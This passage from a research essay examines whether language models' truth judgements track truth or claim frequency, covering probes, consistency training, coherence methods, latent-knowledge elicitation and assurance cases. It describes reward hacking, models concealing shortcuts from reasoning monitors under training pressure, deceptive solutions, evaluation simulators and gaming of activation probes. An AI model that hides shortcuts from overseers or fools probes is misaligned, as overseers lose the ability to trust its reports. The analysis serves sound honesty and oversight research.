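| True | "Lisbon is in Portugal." A model that follows truth and a model that follows frequency both accept this and reject its negation. | "Canberra is the capital of Australia." A model that follows truth accepts this and rejects its negation. A model that follows frequency does the opposite. |
| False | "Sydney is the capital of Australia." A model that follows truth rejects this and accepts its negation. A model that follows frequency does the opposite. | "Lisbon is in Spain." Both models reject this and accept its negation. |

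With 250 claims in each cell, a model that follows truth is right 100% of the time and a model that follows frequency is right 50% of the time. Both are perfectly consistent in all four cells, so their consistency scores are the same. An examiner can distinguish them by their accuracy on rarely asserted truths and often asserted falsehoods, but measuring that accuracy requires an answer key. The negations are still useful for exposing a model that judges claims by how familiar their words are.

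A real model may follow both truth and frequency, and the design can measure how much each matters. Imagine a model that accepts these shares of the claims:

| | Often asserted | Rarely asserted |
|---|---|---|
| True | 98% | 70% |
| False | 40% | 5% |

Truth raises acceptance by 58 percentage points among often asserted claims and by 65 among rarely asserted ones, an average of 61.5. Frequency raises acceptance by 28 points among true claims and by 35 among false ones, an average of 31.5. On an ordinary test set, where nearly all claims are either true and often asserted or false and rarely asserted, this model would be right more than 95% of the time, and the effect of frequency would be almost invisible.

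A model may reject a rarely asserted truth because it never learned it, not because the opposite claim is asserted more often. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* gives the example of "The city of Bissau is in Congo". A map shows that this is false, but the examiner doesn't know whether the model learned anything about Bissau in training. Allowing a third verdict, "neither", helps to distinguish a model that doesn't know from one that has accepted a popular mistake.

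### Likely words and true statements

Marks and Tegmark used negation to create statements that tend to be less likely when they are true. After the words "The city of Paris is not in", LLaMA-2-70B gives "France" the highest probability of any country, although it makes the sentence false. The correlation between truth and log probability was −0.63 for the negated city statements and −0.89 for the negated Spanish statements. A probe that tracked likelihood would therefore tend to get these statements wrong.

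They also built a set of 10,000 texts that make no factual claims. Each text ends in either the most probable next token or the 100th most probable, according to a related model. A probe trained to tell these endings apart learns about likelihood, not truth. Such probes did well on the ordinary Spanish statements, where likely statements are nearly always true, but did worse than chance on sets where likelihood and truth are negatively correlated.

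Probes trained on true and false statements transferred much better. In the two larger LLaMA-2 models, probes trained only on number comparisons, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", classified the Spanish statements with over 95% accuracy. Training on both city statements and their negations also improved results on the negated Spanish statements. The activations must therefore contain truth-related information that likelihood doesn't explain.

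An experiment that changed the model's activations gave a less clear result. Marks and Tegmark moved the activations along a probe's direction and measured how much this closed the gap between the model's answers to true and false statements. In LLaMA-2-13B, the best direction learned from city statements and their negations closed 85% of the gap when it made false statements look true and 97% when it made true statements look false. A direction learned from the texts without factual claims closed 70% and 54% respectively, which is surprisingly high for a direction unrelated to truth. This may be because the experiment was tested on the ordinary Spanish statements, where truth and likelihood almost coincide.

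These controls separate truth from statement likelihood, but not from claim frequency. "Paris is not in France" consists of words that often occur together, yet almost nobody asserts it. A model that followed the majority would correctly reject it, and would get the other negated statements right for the same reason. All these statements fall in the two cells of the design where truth and frequency agree. Likelihood also depends on wording, so a common claim can have a low likelihood in any one of its many wordings. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that their simple, uncontroversial statements can't distinguish truth from what people commonly believe.

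### Stress tests for probes

Truth can also coincide with other properties in the data used to train a probe. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight earlier probes, one of them in two versions, on data that set truth against three such properties:

- Likelihood: the model sees a series of questions in which a scoring rule rewards wrong answers, and most of the answers given are wrong. When it reaches the next question, such as whether 11 is a prime number, the wrong answer has become more probable than the right one.
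- A role's belief: the model plays a character who privately believes that 7 × 6 is 13. The instructions leave it free to agree or disagree with the character.
- Compliance: the model must put its answer in square brackets. The right answer to 7 + 6 appears as "(13)", which breaks the instruction, and the wrong one as "[11]", which follows it.

Von Klinski and colleagues also collected 8,916 answers from three models. Half came from the ordinary assistant and half from the same model playing a role that contradicts basic facts, such as a medieval physician. At first, the true answers all followed the ordinary prompt and the false ones all followed a role-play prompt, so a probe could separate them by detecting the prompt. To prevent this, the researchers placed both the true and the false answer after the same role-play prompt.

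The table shows the results for Llama 3.3 70B. The scores are AUROCs, so 0.5 is chance and 0 means a probe always ranks the false answer above the true one.

| What the probe was trained on | Role-play, same prompt | Likelihood | Role's belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| The same statements in a chat format | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
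| Facts after instructions to be honest or untruthful | 0.824 | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
| A similar contrast, with labels | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Stories in which a character has a reason to lie | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Truthful and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| "Yes" and "no" to "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.325 | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 |
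| "Yes" and "no" to "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |
| New probe, described below | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The earlier probes did worst on the compliance test. Most of them almost always ranked a wrong answer in the correct brackets above a correct answer in the wrong brackets. The only earlier probe that did well on this test ranked every pair in the wrong order when the role held a false belief, so it wasn't tracking truth either.

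Sharing the role-play prompt also revealed weaknesses in probes that had scored well. The "Did you lie?" probe's score fell from 0.901 to 0.328, and the score of the probe trained on the labelled contrast fell from 0.862 to 0.438. Two of the earlier probes hardly changed.

Von Klinski and colleagues trained their new probe on simple factual statements and on questions that came with an instruction to give the wrong answer. For example, the model is told to always say "no" and is then asked whether oxygen has the symbol O. The correct answer, "yes", breaks the instruction and is very improbable, so the probe cannot rely on obedience or likelihood to identify it. The probe's perfect scores on the three special tests are unsurprising, since the team designed its training data to remove these influences. Its role-play score of 0.976 is stronger evidence because the training data contained no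 such roles.

Passing the three tests doesn't guarantee that a probe will work elsewhere. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe passed all three almost perfectly but scored only 0.171 on role-play, so it must have been responding to something else that the tests didn't cover.

The three tests don't control for how often a claim appears in the training data. The likelihood test changes only how probable an answer is in one conversation. The claim that 7 × 6 is 42 appears in texts far more often than the claim that it is 13, so a probe that tracked the majority claim could pass all three tests. It could probably do well on the role-play answers too, because the true answers there are mostly settled facts that modern texts repeat.

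### Famous fiction and invented places

Another approach compares familiar and unfamiliar claims that are neither true nor false of the real world. *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025) took its familiar claims from well-known fiction, such as the statement that the cartoon city Bikini Bottom is in the Pacific Ocean. Its unfamiliar claims used names generated by a program, as in "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates", so a model could not have learned anything about Norminsk from text.

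Researchers trained a probe on activations from sixteen open models to separate true statements from everything else. They then relabelled one kind of made-up claim as true, retrained the probe and counted how many genuinely true statements it no longer classified as true. The models' activations stayed the same, so any change came from a shift in the probe's boundary. As a control, they also relabelled random numbers that had the same general distribution as the activations.

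| Subject | Invented names relabelled | Famous fiction relabelled | Random numbers relabelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locations of cities | 2.1% | 0.4% | 1.8% |
| Uses of medicines | 4.5% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| Definitions of words | 32.7% | 4.1% | 2.6% |

Invented names moved the boundary more than famous fiction did on every subject. For definitions, they changed 40.6% of the verdicts on true statements, including changes from "not true" to "true". But for cities, they had hardly more effect than random numbers.

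The positions of the statements help to explain the difference. The study measured the distance between sets of activations and found that false city statements were 0.40 from true ones, invented ones 0.58 and fictional ones 2.28. A boundary that puts invented claims on the same side as true ones must therefore cut through a crowded region, whereas famous fiction lies far enough away that the probe can group it with true statements with little effect on how it classifies the rest.

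The large effect on definitions did not recur in a revised version of the study, which covered 21 models and changed the design. In almost every case, the retrained probes still accepted more than 90% of the true statements they had accepted before. The effects were larger in the models' written answers when the prompt presented made-up claims as true.

Famous fiction doesn't lie close to true statements, which is evidence that these models don't treat every familiar claim as true. But texts about Bikini Bottom usually make it clear that it is fictional, so a model that followed what most texts assert about the real world would also separate claims about it from true statements. The fictional names also had unusual letter patterns, partly because some came from invented languages, while the program-generated names resembled real ones. Dies and colleagues estimated familiarity from the probabilities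 that models gave to the key words, which again measures likelihood rather than how often a claim appears.

A follow-up asks how well a belief survives alongside the model's other beliefs. In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad, 2026), the stability of a believed claim P is

stability = (number of claims x for which P(P given x) > t) / (number of claims x),

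where x ranges over all the other claims that the model doesn't reject, and t is the lowest probability of any claim that it believes. A model may be equally sure that Paris is in France and that Oslo is in Norway, but if it also finds it plausible that Oslo is in Sweden, its belief about Oslo is less stable.

When a user challenged the models' beliefs, less stable beliefs moved more on average than more stable ones with the same probability in 30 of 36 combinations of model and subject. The models also tended to agree on which beliefs were unusually fragile. This could be because the same claims are asserted often or rarely in their training data, but it could also be due to the statements themselves or the way of measuring. Measuring stability therefore can't replace measuring how often a claim is asserted in the training data.

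### Counting assertions

The most direct control is to count how often each claim is asserted and denied in the training data, then use the counts to fill the four cells. This is possible for models with public training data, such as OLMo. An examiner could look for misconceptions that are stated more often than they are corrected, and match each with an equally common truth on the same subject.

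It is hard to tell whether a text asserts a claim or only mentions it. A search for "Sydney" and "capital of Australia" also finds pages that correct the mistake, jokes about it and quiz questions that list Sydney as a wrong option. The counts by Kandpal and colleagues had a similar problem. Another language model could sort the matches, but it would make mistakes and could miss claims in unexpected wordings. Even with perfect counts, common and rare claims would still differ in other ways, such as how simple they are and how reliable their sources are. The companies behind the strongest models don't publish their training data, so outsiders can't count claims for those models.

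### Planting facts

An experimenter can avoid the counting problem by writing the training texts. For instance, they could invent a bridge and train a model on 900 documents that give its length as 300 metres and 100 that list its three spans as 120, 90 and 70 metres, which add up to 280. If the model gives the length as 280 metres, its answer reflects an inference from the rarer documents rather than the more common assertion. Varying the numbers of documents would show how large a majority it takes to change the answer.

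But the bridge doesn't exist, so 280 is its true length only because the experimenter has decided that the spans are right. A sensible reader might trust the 900 documents instead. Krestnikov's maths problems avoid this because arithmetic determines the answer, but they don't test remembered facts. Experimenters can also plant falsehoods about real things, although these compete with everything else the model has learned. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) cites work by Slocum and colleagues, which found that extra training can plant beliefs that behave much like genuine knowledge, but that beliefs contradicting basic facts about the world remain fragile. Such training also comes after the model has read most of its data, so 1,000 planted documents may have a different effect from 1,000 documents scattered through the original training.

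### Facts that changed

A common claim can become false when the world changes. For seventy years, texts correctly described the British monarch as a queen, but since September 2022 the monarch has been a king. For a while after such a change, most of the training text on the subject is out of date, so a model that judged claims by their frequency would give the old answer. Researchers can find many similar cases among office holders, records and national capitals.

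The main weakness is that the texts disagree because they were written at different times. The older texts were right when they were written, and newer ones often mention the change. A model can learn to prefer recent information without being able to reject a mistake that people still repeat. A wrong answer is also hard to interpret, because the model's training data may have ended before the change or included too little about it.

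Abandoned scientific theories suit this problem better, since their claims were false even when people believed them. Sturgeon and colleagues compared false claims that people of a past era believed, such as the claim that a "luminiferous aether" carries light, with false claims on the same topics that those people would have rejected. Old texts assert only the first kind, so the comparison is a useful way to vary past assertion while keeping truth fixed.

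The experiment tested whether role-play changes what a model represents as true. Llama 3.3 70B played fifteen historical roles, and a probe measured its judgements on a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1. After the model was trained on answers in character, the old beliefs scored 0.43, only 0.05 higher than before, so they had already scored about 0.38 without any role-play.

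That starting score is what one would expect if the probe scored false claims as truer because people had once asserted them. But the reference falsehoods may be more obviously false, so the fair comparison is with false claims that the era rejected. Even a clear difference between the accepted and rejected claims wouldn't prove that frequency affects the score, because errors that learned people once believed are probably more plausible than errors that nobody made. Sturgeon and colleagues note that their probes may track how likely a statement is to appear.

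### Claims nobody has written down

An examiner can also choose claims that have probably never been written down. For example, it is very unlikely that anyone had ever written that 48,271 × 6,093 = 294,115,203, which is true, or that the product is 294,115,303, which is false. A model can't choose between them by how often each has been asserted, so if it reliably gets thousands of such claims right, it must be using something other than frequency. Anyone can generate new examples at random and check the answers with a calculator.

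Success on sums mostly shows that the model can calculate. It may judge sums by working them out but judge claims about capitals by recalling what most texts say, so this success doesn't show that it can reject a popular falsehood about a capital. Calculations that have a popular wrong answer, such as the length of Mercury's day, are more informative because the answer the model can work out differs from the one people usually give.

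An examiner could connect the two kinds of claim by training a probe only on random calculations, where frequency can't help, and then applying it to common misconceptions that the model has the information to reject. Marks and Tegmark found encouraging transfer from number comparisons to Spanish words, but most texts get those translations right. If the probe classified the misconceptions as false, this would be good evidence that the model represents truth separately from popularity. If it classified them as true, either the model represents them as true or the probe failed to transfer, and the examiner would need further tests to tell which.

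## What does a passed check show if the model was trained to pass it?

A passed check is weaker evidence of reliability if developers have trained the model to pass it, because unreliable models can learn to pass too. Suppose that, without this training, 95% of reliable models and 30% of unreliable ones pass a set of checks. A pass then multiplies the odds that a model is reliable by 0.95/0.30, or about 3.2. If training raises the two pass rates to 99% and 90%, a pass multiplies the odds by only 1.1. A failure still divides the odds by 10, compared with 14 without the training.

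The training may also have made some of the models more reliable, so a developer can have good reason to train on consistency even though a pass is then weaker evidence of reliability.

Google saw a similar loss of evidence when it applied a training penalty to a model's written reasoning. Models sometimes earn a high score in training through a shortcut, such as writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem, and they often mention the shortcut in their reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes the effect in a small training run that was not part of any product. According to the passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words connected with shortcuts became 61% rarer, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a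 comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. Anyone who judged the penalised run by its reasoning would have thought that shortcuts were becoming rarer.

The analogy is imperfect because a mention of a shortcut is only a sign of a problem, whereas a contradiction contains an actual error. Removing a contradiction means changing at least one answer, and that change may correct the wrong one.

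### Two ways to remove a contradiction

Suppose a model accepts both the true claim "The Danube flows into the Black Sea" and its negation. Training can teach it to reject the negation, which makes both answers right, or to reject the claim, which makes both wrong. A check of consistency alone rewards both changes equally.

The judge who errs independently on 20% of statements gets both answers right in 64% of pairs, gets both wrong in 4%, and gives contradictory answers in the remaining 32%. The table shows what happens if training resolves every contradiction and leaves the other pairs unchanged.

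| Contradictions resolved in favour of the right answer | Pairs that pass | Accuracy | Chance that a passing answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 68% | 80% | 94% |
| All | 100% | 96% | 96% |
| Three quarters | 100% | 88% | 88% |
| Half | 100% | 80% | 80% |
| None | 100% | 64% | 64% |

Accuracy improves if training resolves more than half of the contradictions correctly. But a pass remains as reliable a sign of correct judgements as before only if training resolves at least 94% of the contradictions correctly, because the newly consistent pairs join a group in which 94% were already right. An examiner without an answer key can't tell which of the last four rows describes the trained model, since it passes every check in all of them.

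A penalty on inconsistent probabilities doesn't favour the right answer. Suppose the penalty is [P(p) + P(not-p) − 1]², and the model gives a true claim 0.6 and its negation 0.9. The sum is 0.5 too high, and the penalty pushes both numbers down equally. If training could move them freely, they would end at 0.35 and 0.65. The model originally accepted both statements, so one verdict was right. After training, it would reject the true claim and accept the false negation, so both verdicts would be wrong. If it had started with 0.9 for the claim and 0.6 for the negation, both would have ended up right. The model ends up accepting whichever statement it originally gave the higher probability, so this kind of training helps a model that is usually more confident when it is right.

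In a real network, training can't adjust the two probabilities freely, because each adjustment also changes many other answers. If a false answer conflicts with much of what the model says elsewhere, correcting it may take fewer changes than making the other answers fit it. Contradictions that come from mishandling "not" should also be fairly safe to train away, since the model can learn to process negation properly without changing its judgements about rivers.

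Consistency training is more dangerous when the model's mistake is firmly held. A model that accepts "Sydney is the capital of Australia" may also accept "Sydney is not the capital of Australia" because of a slip. Training it to be consistent would probably remove the second answer, which was the only correct one.

A model can also avoid the penalty for inconsistency by assigning every claim a probability of 0.5, which is why contrast-consistent search needed a second term that rewards confidence. Or it may learn to be consistent only on questions that resemble the training questions. Checks that differ in kind from those used in training are therefore better evidence of reliability. If developers trained a model only on pairs of a claim and its negation, for example, good results on Potash's questions with a hidden step would still be informative.

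### Why train on consistency at all?

Training a model to pass consistency checks is useful mainly because it doesn't depend on people's ratings, which become unreliable when a task is too hard for people to judge. If a model's answers are already more accurate than its raters' judgements, training on the raters' mistakes can make the model worse.

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, developed a method for this situation called internal coherence maximisation. It starts with a model that has only learned to predict text and a list of unlabelled examples, such as proposed answers to quiz questions. It then searches for a set of "true" and "false" labels with a high score:

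score = α × (sum of log P(label given all the other labelled examples)) − (number of contradictions).

The first term, mutual predictability, is high if the model could guess each label from the others. The number α sets its weight, and Wen and colleagues usually started with 50. The search works as follows:

1. Give a few examples, typically eight, random labels.
2. Pick another example and give it the label that the model finds most probable after reading the examples labelled so far.
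3. If the new label contradicts an existing one, try every consistent combination for the two examples and choose the one with the highest score.
4. Keep the change if the total score has risen. If the score has fallen, keep the change anyway with a probability that depends on the size of the drop and shrinks over time.
5. Return to step 2, sometimes picking an example that already has a label so that early mistakes can be corrected.

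Accepting some bad changes stops the search from getting stuck. With the published settings, it would accept a drop of 5 points about 61% of the time at the first step and about 2% of the time at the thousandth.

Mutual predictability also helps distinguish a set of labels from the same set with every label reversed, which is just as consistent. Wen and colleagues give an example with four statements: that lying is more harmless than honesty, that cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and the reverse of each. Exactly one statement in each pair should be true, which leaves four ways to label them. The model assigns higher probability to the labels that favour honesty and correct code than to the opposite labels, because it has learned what "harmless" means. When the search started with every label wrong, the final accuracy was only moderately lower.

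Wen and colleagues then trained Llama 3.1 models on the labels and tested them on new examples. The table compares their results with those from training on other labels and from contrast-consistent search (CCS).

| Task | Labels found by the search | Comparison labels | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging answers to questions about common misconceptions | 90.9% | 92.0% (correct labels) | 63.0% |
| Checking solutions to school maths problems | 77.0% | 78.1% (correct labels) | 67.0% |
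| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | 68.0% | 65.5% (one person's label for each pair) | 53.0% |
| Guessing which of two blog posts a man wrote | 79.7% | 80.5% (correct labels) | not tested |

The result on misconceptions is especially relevant because a model that followed popular belief would do badly there. It suggests that searching for consistent labels can find the truth even when many people are mistaken. However, many texts correct these well-known misconceptions, and Wen and colleagues couldn't rule out that Llama's training data, which isn't public, contained the test.

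Logical consistency contributed less to these results than the method's name suggests. Removing it lowered accuracy on the misconceptions only moderately. It was essential for choosing between replies, though, because without it the search almost always gave every example the same label. Wen and colleagues consider mutual predictability the more important term, so the results probably come mostly from what the model had already learned about truth, correctness and helpfulness.

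The method fails if the model hasn't learned the relevant idea, or if another idea is more prominent. Wen and colleagues invented a person who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, and asked the model only which of two poems was better. The labels from the search matched this person's taste no better than chance. The search removes contradictions here as it does on the misconceptions, so consistent labels don't show whether the search has found the intended idea.

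People's judgements can be consistent and still wrong. In the blog task, the five annotators never contradicted themselves when comparing posts, but they were right only 60% of the time. A model that learned to copy them would pass every check on swapped pairs while getting 40% of the pairs wrong.

### Can a coherent falsehood win?

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) offers a theory of why such methods work. In the paper, "coherence" means the log probability that a pretrained model gives to a set of answers taken together. This differs from coherence in the sense of obeying the laws of probability, so "joint predictability" is a clearer name.

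In one example, a model has to guess which sauces a person puts on burgers and fries. There is a 30% chance that the person puts mayonnaise on both, and a 17.5% chance of each of the four combinations of mustard and ketchup. For burgers alone, mustard is a better guess than mayonnaise, at 35% against 30%. But mayonnaise on both is the most probable combination, so a method that maximises joint predictability chooses it. The example also shows a weakness of the method, because the most predictable set of answers still has a 70% chance of being wrong.

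Qiu and colleagues prove that joint predictability limits how misleading a test on known answers can be. Suppose an examiner knows the answers to N randomly chosen questions, and it takes b bits to describe all of the model's answers using the pretrained model's probabilities. A more predictable set of answers needs fewer bits. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, the accuracy on the known questions differs from the accuracy on all the questions by at most

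√[(2b + log₂e + log₂(1/δ)) / 2N].

If b is 100 and δ is 0.05, the limit is 32 percentage points with 1,000 known answers and 10 points with 10,000. Without known answers there is no limit, so the result supports using consistency only when it is combined with known answers.

Another theorem shows that a lower limit on accuracy in the worst cases is highest when the probabilities come from the model closest to the process that generates the correct answers. Qiu and colleagues argue that this is in practice a pretrained language model. They warn that maximising this limit doesn't prove their method is the best, and they haven't compared it with the alternatives. Their argument is weakest where most texts are wrong, since the model that best predicts text may then be a poor guide to the truth.

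Qiu and colleagues address the objection that training for consistency could settle on a conspiracy theory or some other coherent falsehood. They reply that the pretrained model has already learned a great deal about the world, so most false systems conflict with its knowledge and get a low score. They also argue that models that reason better will detect subtler contradictions, and that people have usually exposed false ideologies by finding that they clashed with new observations or ideas, as the defence of slavery clashed with the idea of universal human rights. They leave open whether all this is enough to single out one best set of beliefs.

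The reply is convincing for an elaborate conspiracy theory, which contradicts thousands of ordinary facts, but less so for a common mistake that conflicts with few other facts. Krestnikov trained small models on equal numbers of true and systematically false solutions, and they mostly showed no preference for the true ones. Text prediction alone may therefore not give a model the knowledge that the reply depends on.

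An experiment by Qiu and colleagues shows that joint predictability can reveal deception. They had GPT-5 solve groups of about five related maths problems, sometimes honestly and sometimes with instructions to be wrong but convincing. Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, assigned the deceptive solutions higher probability than the honest ones when it scored them one at a time. But the honest solutions in a group made each other more predictable than the deceptive ones did. Qiu and colleagues explain that someone writing a deceptive argument has to avoid true statements that would expose it, so the argument fits less well with related material.

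But GPT-5 had not been trained to beat this measure, and Qiu and colleagues say it is unclear whether the measure would detect deception by a model that had been. They also suggest that being plausible across many related contexts amounts to being truthful. Their experiment doesn't test this, and a widely shared false belief is a counterexample.

Optimising joint predictability too hard can reduce accuracy. Qiu and colleagues repeatedly had Llama 3.2 1B replace its answers to 100 maths problems while reading its other current answers. Some early runs collapsed, they think because the answers became predictable without being right. They stabilised the process by drawing half of the new answers from the model's original behaviour. Average accuracy then rose from 24.9% to 35.6% over 40 rounds. The best round in each run averaged 45.9%, but picking the best round afterwards exaggerates what a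 user could achieve. They recommend stopping when accuracy begins to fall, but this requires some known answers.

### Scientist AI

A different approach is to change the training data. In ordinary training text, a false claim looks the same as a true one. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system called Scientist AI, whose data would separate "someone wrote x" from "x is true". For instance, the data would record that the Flat Earth Society's website stated in 2025 that the Earth constantly accelerates upwards, which is a true statement about a false claim. Only measurements, computed results and proven statements would enter the data as facts.

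Whenever the data includes a report that someone claimed x, the system must consider the truth of x as one possible explanation for the claim. A part called the Predictor estimates the probability of x from all the data.

This could separate truth from popularity, depending on how well the Predictor models why people make mistakes. Suppose again that 600 of 1,000 web pages give Sydney as Australia's capital. Suppose also that the Predictor has learned that 95% of pages name a country's largest city as its capital when that is correct, but only 60% do when it is a popular mistake. The 600 pages would then be strong evidence against Sydney, because about 950 would name it if it were the capital. If the Predictor instead assumed that pages are right 60% of the time whichever city is the capital, the same pages would lead it to conclude that Sydney is the capital.

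The training target is the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that follow from the system's starting assumptions and data. The penalty must be zero for these probabilities and positive for all others. Since the posterior obeys the laws of probability, any inconsistent set of answers incurs a penalty. Unlike the loss in contrast-consistent search, the penalty would also apply to consistent answers that don't fit the data, such as a probability of 0.99 that the Earth is flat and 0.01 that it isn't.

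Bengio and colleagues call the Predictor honest if it comes close to the posterior and its answers don't depend on what effects they would have. The argument that training would produce such a Predictor rests on several assumptions:

- The data is informative enough, and nobody has selected it in order to steer the system's conclusions.
- The explanations that fit the data best rely on facts about the world, rather than only on who said what.
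- The phrase "x is true" comes to mean that x is true, and not, for example, that experts would say so.
- Training brings the Predictor close to the posterior on the questions that people will ask.
- Training never rewards the Predictor for the consequences of its answers.

They support the second and third assumptions by arguing that a single fact can explain what many people say in many languages and contexts more compactly than a separate account of each statement. They present both assumptions as premises that researchers still need to test in a working system. They haven't specified a complete method for turning ordinary text into the required records.

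Bengio and colleagues list several limits of their argument. It shows safety relative to the posterior rather than to the truth, so it leaves open whether the data contains enough information to recognise a particular danger. It doesn't cover honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. It also doesn't fully solve the problem of getting a model to express what it has learned, because the network could contain beliefs that it never puts into words.

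One proposed test of what "x is true" has come to mean is to check the Predictor's answers on paraphrases, contradictions and entailments. But the training already penalises violations of the laws of probability, so passing these checks would be weak evidence that the phrase has the right meaning. A Predictor for which "x is true" meant "experts would agree that x" could pass nearly all of them. Another proposed check, comparing answers about "x is true" with answers about "someone claimed x", would be more informative if it included cases where experts are wrong and the data contains evidence against their view.

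### A model that answers as its evaluator would

In 2021, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which is how to train a model to report what it knows even when people can't check its answers. They warned that a model might instead learn to say what a human evaluator would believe, and called such a model the human simulator. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, call it an evaluation simulator, because the evaluator need not be a person.

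In one of their examples, developers train a model to classify code as correct or incorrect, using a human engineer's labels. Suppose the engineer labels every training example correctly but would miss a well-hidden bug.

| Code | In training? | Honest model | Evaluation simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bug | yes | "correct" | "correct" |
| Obvious bug | yes | "incorrect" | "incorrect" |
| Hidden bug | no | "incorrect" | "correct" |

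The two models behave identically in training, so they earn the same reward.

Consistency checks don't separate them either. Given the code with the hidden bug, the simulator predicts what the engineer would believe and bases every answer on that. Its answers are that the code is correct, contains no bug, and will produce the right output. These answers are consistent with each other because the engineer's mistaken beliefs about the code are. If the engineer would contradict themselves, the simulator might too, but training on consistency could teach it to imitate a more careful engineer who is wrong about the same bug.

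Friedl and colleagues define an honest answer as the one that the model itself considers most probable. They prove two results about models that are "robustly capable", meaning that they choose the answers with the highest expected reward under all the relevant conditions:

- If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the model can learn to predict, every robustly capable model is an evaluation simulator. Giving the answer that the evaluator wrongly believes earns more reward than giving the honest one.
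- If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce an evaluation simulator. This holds for any training method that has no preference among robustly capable models.

The proof of the second result compares the goal of giving the true answer with the goal of giving the evaluator's answer. Both goals lead to the same behaviour on every training example, so rewards for behaviour can't determine which one the model acquires. Friedl and colleagues conclude that training methods whose feedback depends only on behaviour can't guarantee an honest model, even if all the feedback is correct.

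Adding a reward for consistency wouldn't change this as long as the simulator's answers are also consistent. Applying the reward to questions too hard for the evaluator wouldn't help either, because the simulator can answer those consistently too.

The theorem rules out certainty, but it doesn't establish how likely a simulator is. Training methods tend to produce some models more often than others. If an honest model is simpler to learn than a simulator, which has to represent both the world and the evaluator's beliefs about it, ordinary training might usually produce the honest one, though nobody has shown that it does. The theorem also assumes that the model and its developers describe the world in the same terms.

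Friedl and colleagues say their results also apply to Scientist AI. Its training wouldn't reward the Predictor for matching a person's opinion, which removes the most direct way for training to produce a simulator. But some process has to determine which records count as facts. If that process is reliable on the training data but unreliable elsewhere, a Predictor that has learned what the process would accept fits the data as well as one that has learned what is true. The assumption about the meaning of "x is true" has to rule out this possibility.

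### What testing can still do

The theorem is about training and doesn't rule out tests that use information the evaluator didn't have. An examiner can plant a bug that the evaluator would miss and ask the model whether the code is correct. An evaluation simulator will say yes, while an honest model that has found the bug will say no. Later events can also reveal the evaluator's mistakes, as when a program that passed inspection fails in use. These tests require known answers to questions the evaluator would get wrong. A model that misses the bug will also say yes, so the examiner needs separate evidence that the model can find such bugs.

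If developers train a model on the cases it failed, those cases are no longer an independent test. The model may become honest, or it may learn to predict the judgements of an evaluator who knows about planted bugs. Telling these apart requires new cases that would fool even that evaluator.

Friedl and colleagues suggest basing feedback on a model's internal activations, not only on its behaviour. Developers could in principle use a probe that detects the model's own judgement of the code to reward the model for reporting that judgement. But once the probe's output affects the reward, the model may learn to produce activations that earn the reward without reporting its judgement more honestly. Developers who use one probe for training therefore need other evidence to test the result, and a second probe trained on the same examples could miss the same failures.

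## What would an assurance case have to rule out?

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system has a required property in a stated use. When the property is safety, engineers call it a safety case. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) recount in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, and AI developers have recently started to write them too. Anyone who writes an assurance case for a model's truth judgements has to state which conclusion each test result supports. Consistency results support a much weaker conclusion than that the model's error rate is low.

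### How a case is built

Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, describes an assurance case as a claim that states the property, evidence about the system's design and tests, and an argument that explains why the evidence is enough to establish the claim. Some steps in the argument are deductive, so true premises guarantee the conclusion, while others are inductive and only make it probable. Rushby notes that there is no generally agreed way to assess inductive arguments.

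*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) uses three kinds of step in a safety argument. Decomposition splits a claim into parts that together imply it. Evidence incorporation supports a claim directly with facts such as test results. Substitution infers what the user needs to know from what the developer has measured. In the paper's invented example, the measured fact is that no new type of cyberattack has caused more than $1 billion of damage in the seven days after its detection, and the conclusion is that no AI-assisted attack will do so either. This step needs a justification, called a warrant, such as a reason to think that future attacks will resemble past ones.

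A defeater is a specific doubt that, if true, would invalidate a step in the argument. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a claim that a drone can fly safely in the current wind, which fails if there is unexpected turbulence higher up. Rebutting defeaters dispute the claim itself, undermining defeaters dispute the evidence, and undercutting defeaters dispute the inference from the evidence to the claim. If the claim is that a model is rarely wrong, a long list of its mistakes would rebut it, and a faulty answer key would undermine the evidence for it. The possibility that a model makes consistent mistakes undercuts any argument from consistency to reliability, because the test results can be sound while the conclusion is false.

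A case must also state the conditions under which it holds. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) adds that reviewers should assume a system is unsafe unless the arguments convince them otherwise.

### A case for checking textbooks

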